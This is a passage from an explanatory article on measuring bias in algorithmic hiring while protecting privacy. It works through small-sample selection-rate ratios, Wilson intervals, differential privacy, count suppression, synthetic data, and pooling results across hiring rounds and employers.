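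LinkedIn runs a similar computation between two of its own systems, without involving an outside body. It calculates the ethnicity probabilities for each test, never stores them, and lets members opt out. This is simpler to organise, but members have to trust LinkedIn to keep the systems apart.

### When one person changes the answer

Encryption protects the data used in a calculation, but the result can still expose someone. If a company publishes a selection rate of 0% for an ethnic group with one applicant, anyone who knows that applicant's ethnicity learns that the company rejected them. The usual protections for small groups can make the result useless for detecting bias.

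Suppose an employer selects 3 of 12 minority candidates and 100 of 300 others. The selection rates are 25% and 33%, a ratio of 0.75. With one more minority selection the ratio would be 1.00, and with one fewer it would be 0.50. He and colleagues recommend publishing a margin of error with each metric. The Wilson interval, one of the methods they suggest for small samples, gives a range of 9% to 53% for the minority selection rate. If the other group's rate is treated as fixed, the ratio could range from about 0.27 to 1.60.

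*Differential privacy* adds random noise so that the published figures depend very little on any one person. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an advertising system that combines differential privacy with guesses of race from surnames and postcodes, and looks people up in batches to get totals by race. Suppose the employer adds noise with an average size of one person (a Laplace distribution with scale 1) to the count of three minority selections. The noise alone would lift the ratio of selection rates to 0.80 or more about 41% of the time. If 300 of 1,200 people in the minority group and 10,000 of 30,000 in the comparison group were selected, the same noise would typically move the ratio by only 0.0025.

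Another option is to suppress small counts. If the employer hides every count below five, outsiders cannot see the three selections they would need to calculate the ratio. The employer must also hide either the total of 103 selections or the other group's 100, because a reader could otherwise work out the three by subtraction.

*Synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate real ones, can't supply the missing information. Van Bekkum notes that a developer needs a representative sample of real sensitive data to create synthetic data. If software generated 1,200 minority candidates from these 12, about 300 would be selected, and the ratio of 0.75 would look far more certain than it is. Synthetic records are more useful for checking that the software calculates correctly, which is how He and colleagues used them.

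Pooling hiring rounds adds real candidates to the sample. Suppose ten identical rounds selected 30 of 120 minority candidates and 1,000 of 3,000 others. The gap in selection rates would still fall just short of statistical significance (z = 1.90), but one more minority selection would raise the ratio of those rates only from 0.75 to 0.775. The employer might wait years for ten rounds, and the vendor could change the tool in the meantime. Article 4a may also require the employer to delete the individual records, although it could keep totals that identify nobody.

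Pooling across employers is faster but can hide a gap, as the New York example with a perfect combined ratio showed. An analyst can instead calculate a ratio for each employer and then average the ratios. He and colleagues advise reporting two averages, one weighted by size and one that counts every unit equally. Suppose one employer has 1,000 minority applicants and a ratio of 1.00, while nine others have 20 each and a ratio of 0.60. The weighted average is 0.94 and the unweighted average is 0.64. The unweighted average reveals the problem at the small employers, but it gives a ratio based on 20 people as much influence as one based on 1,000.
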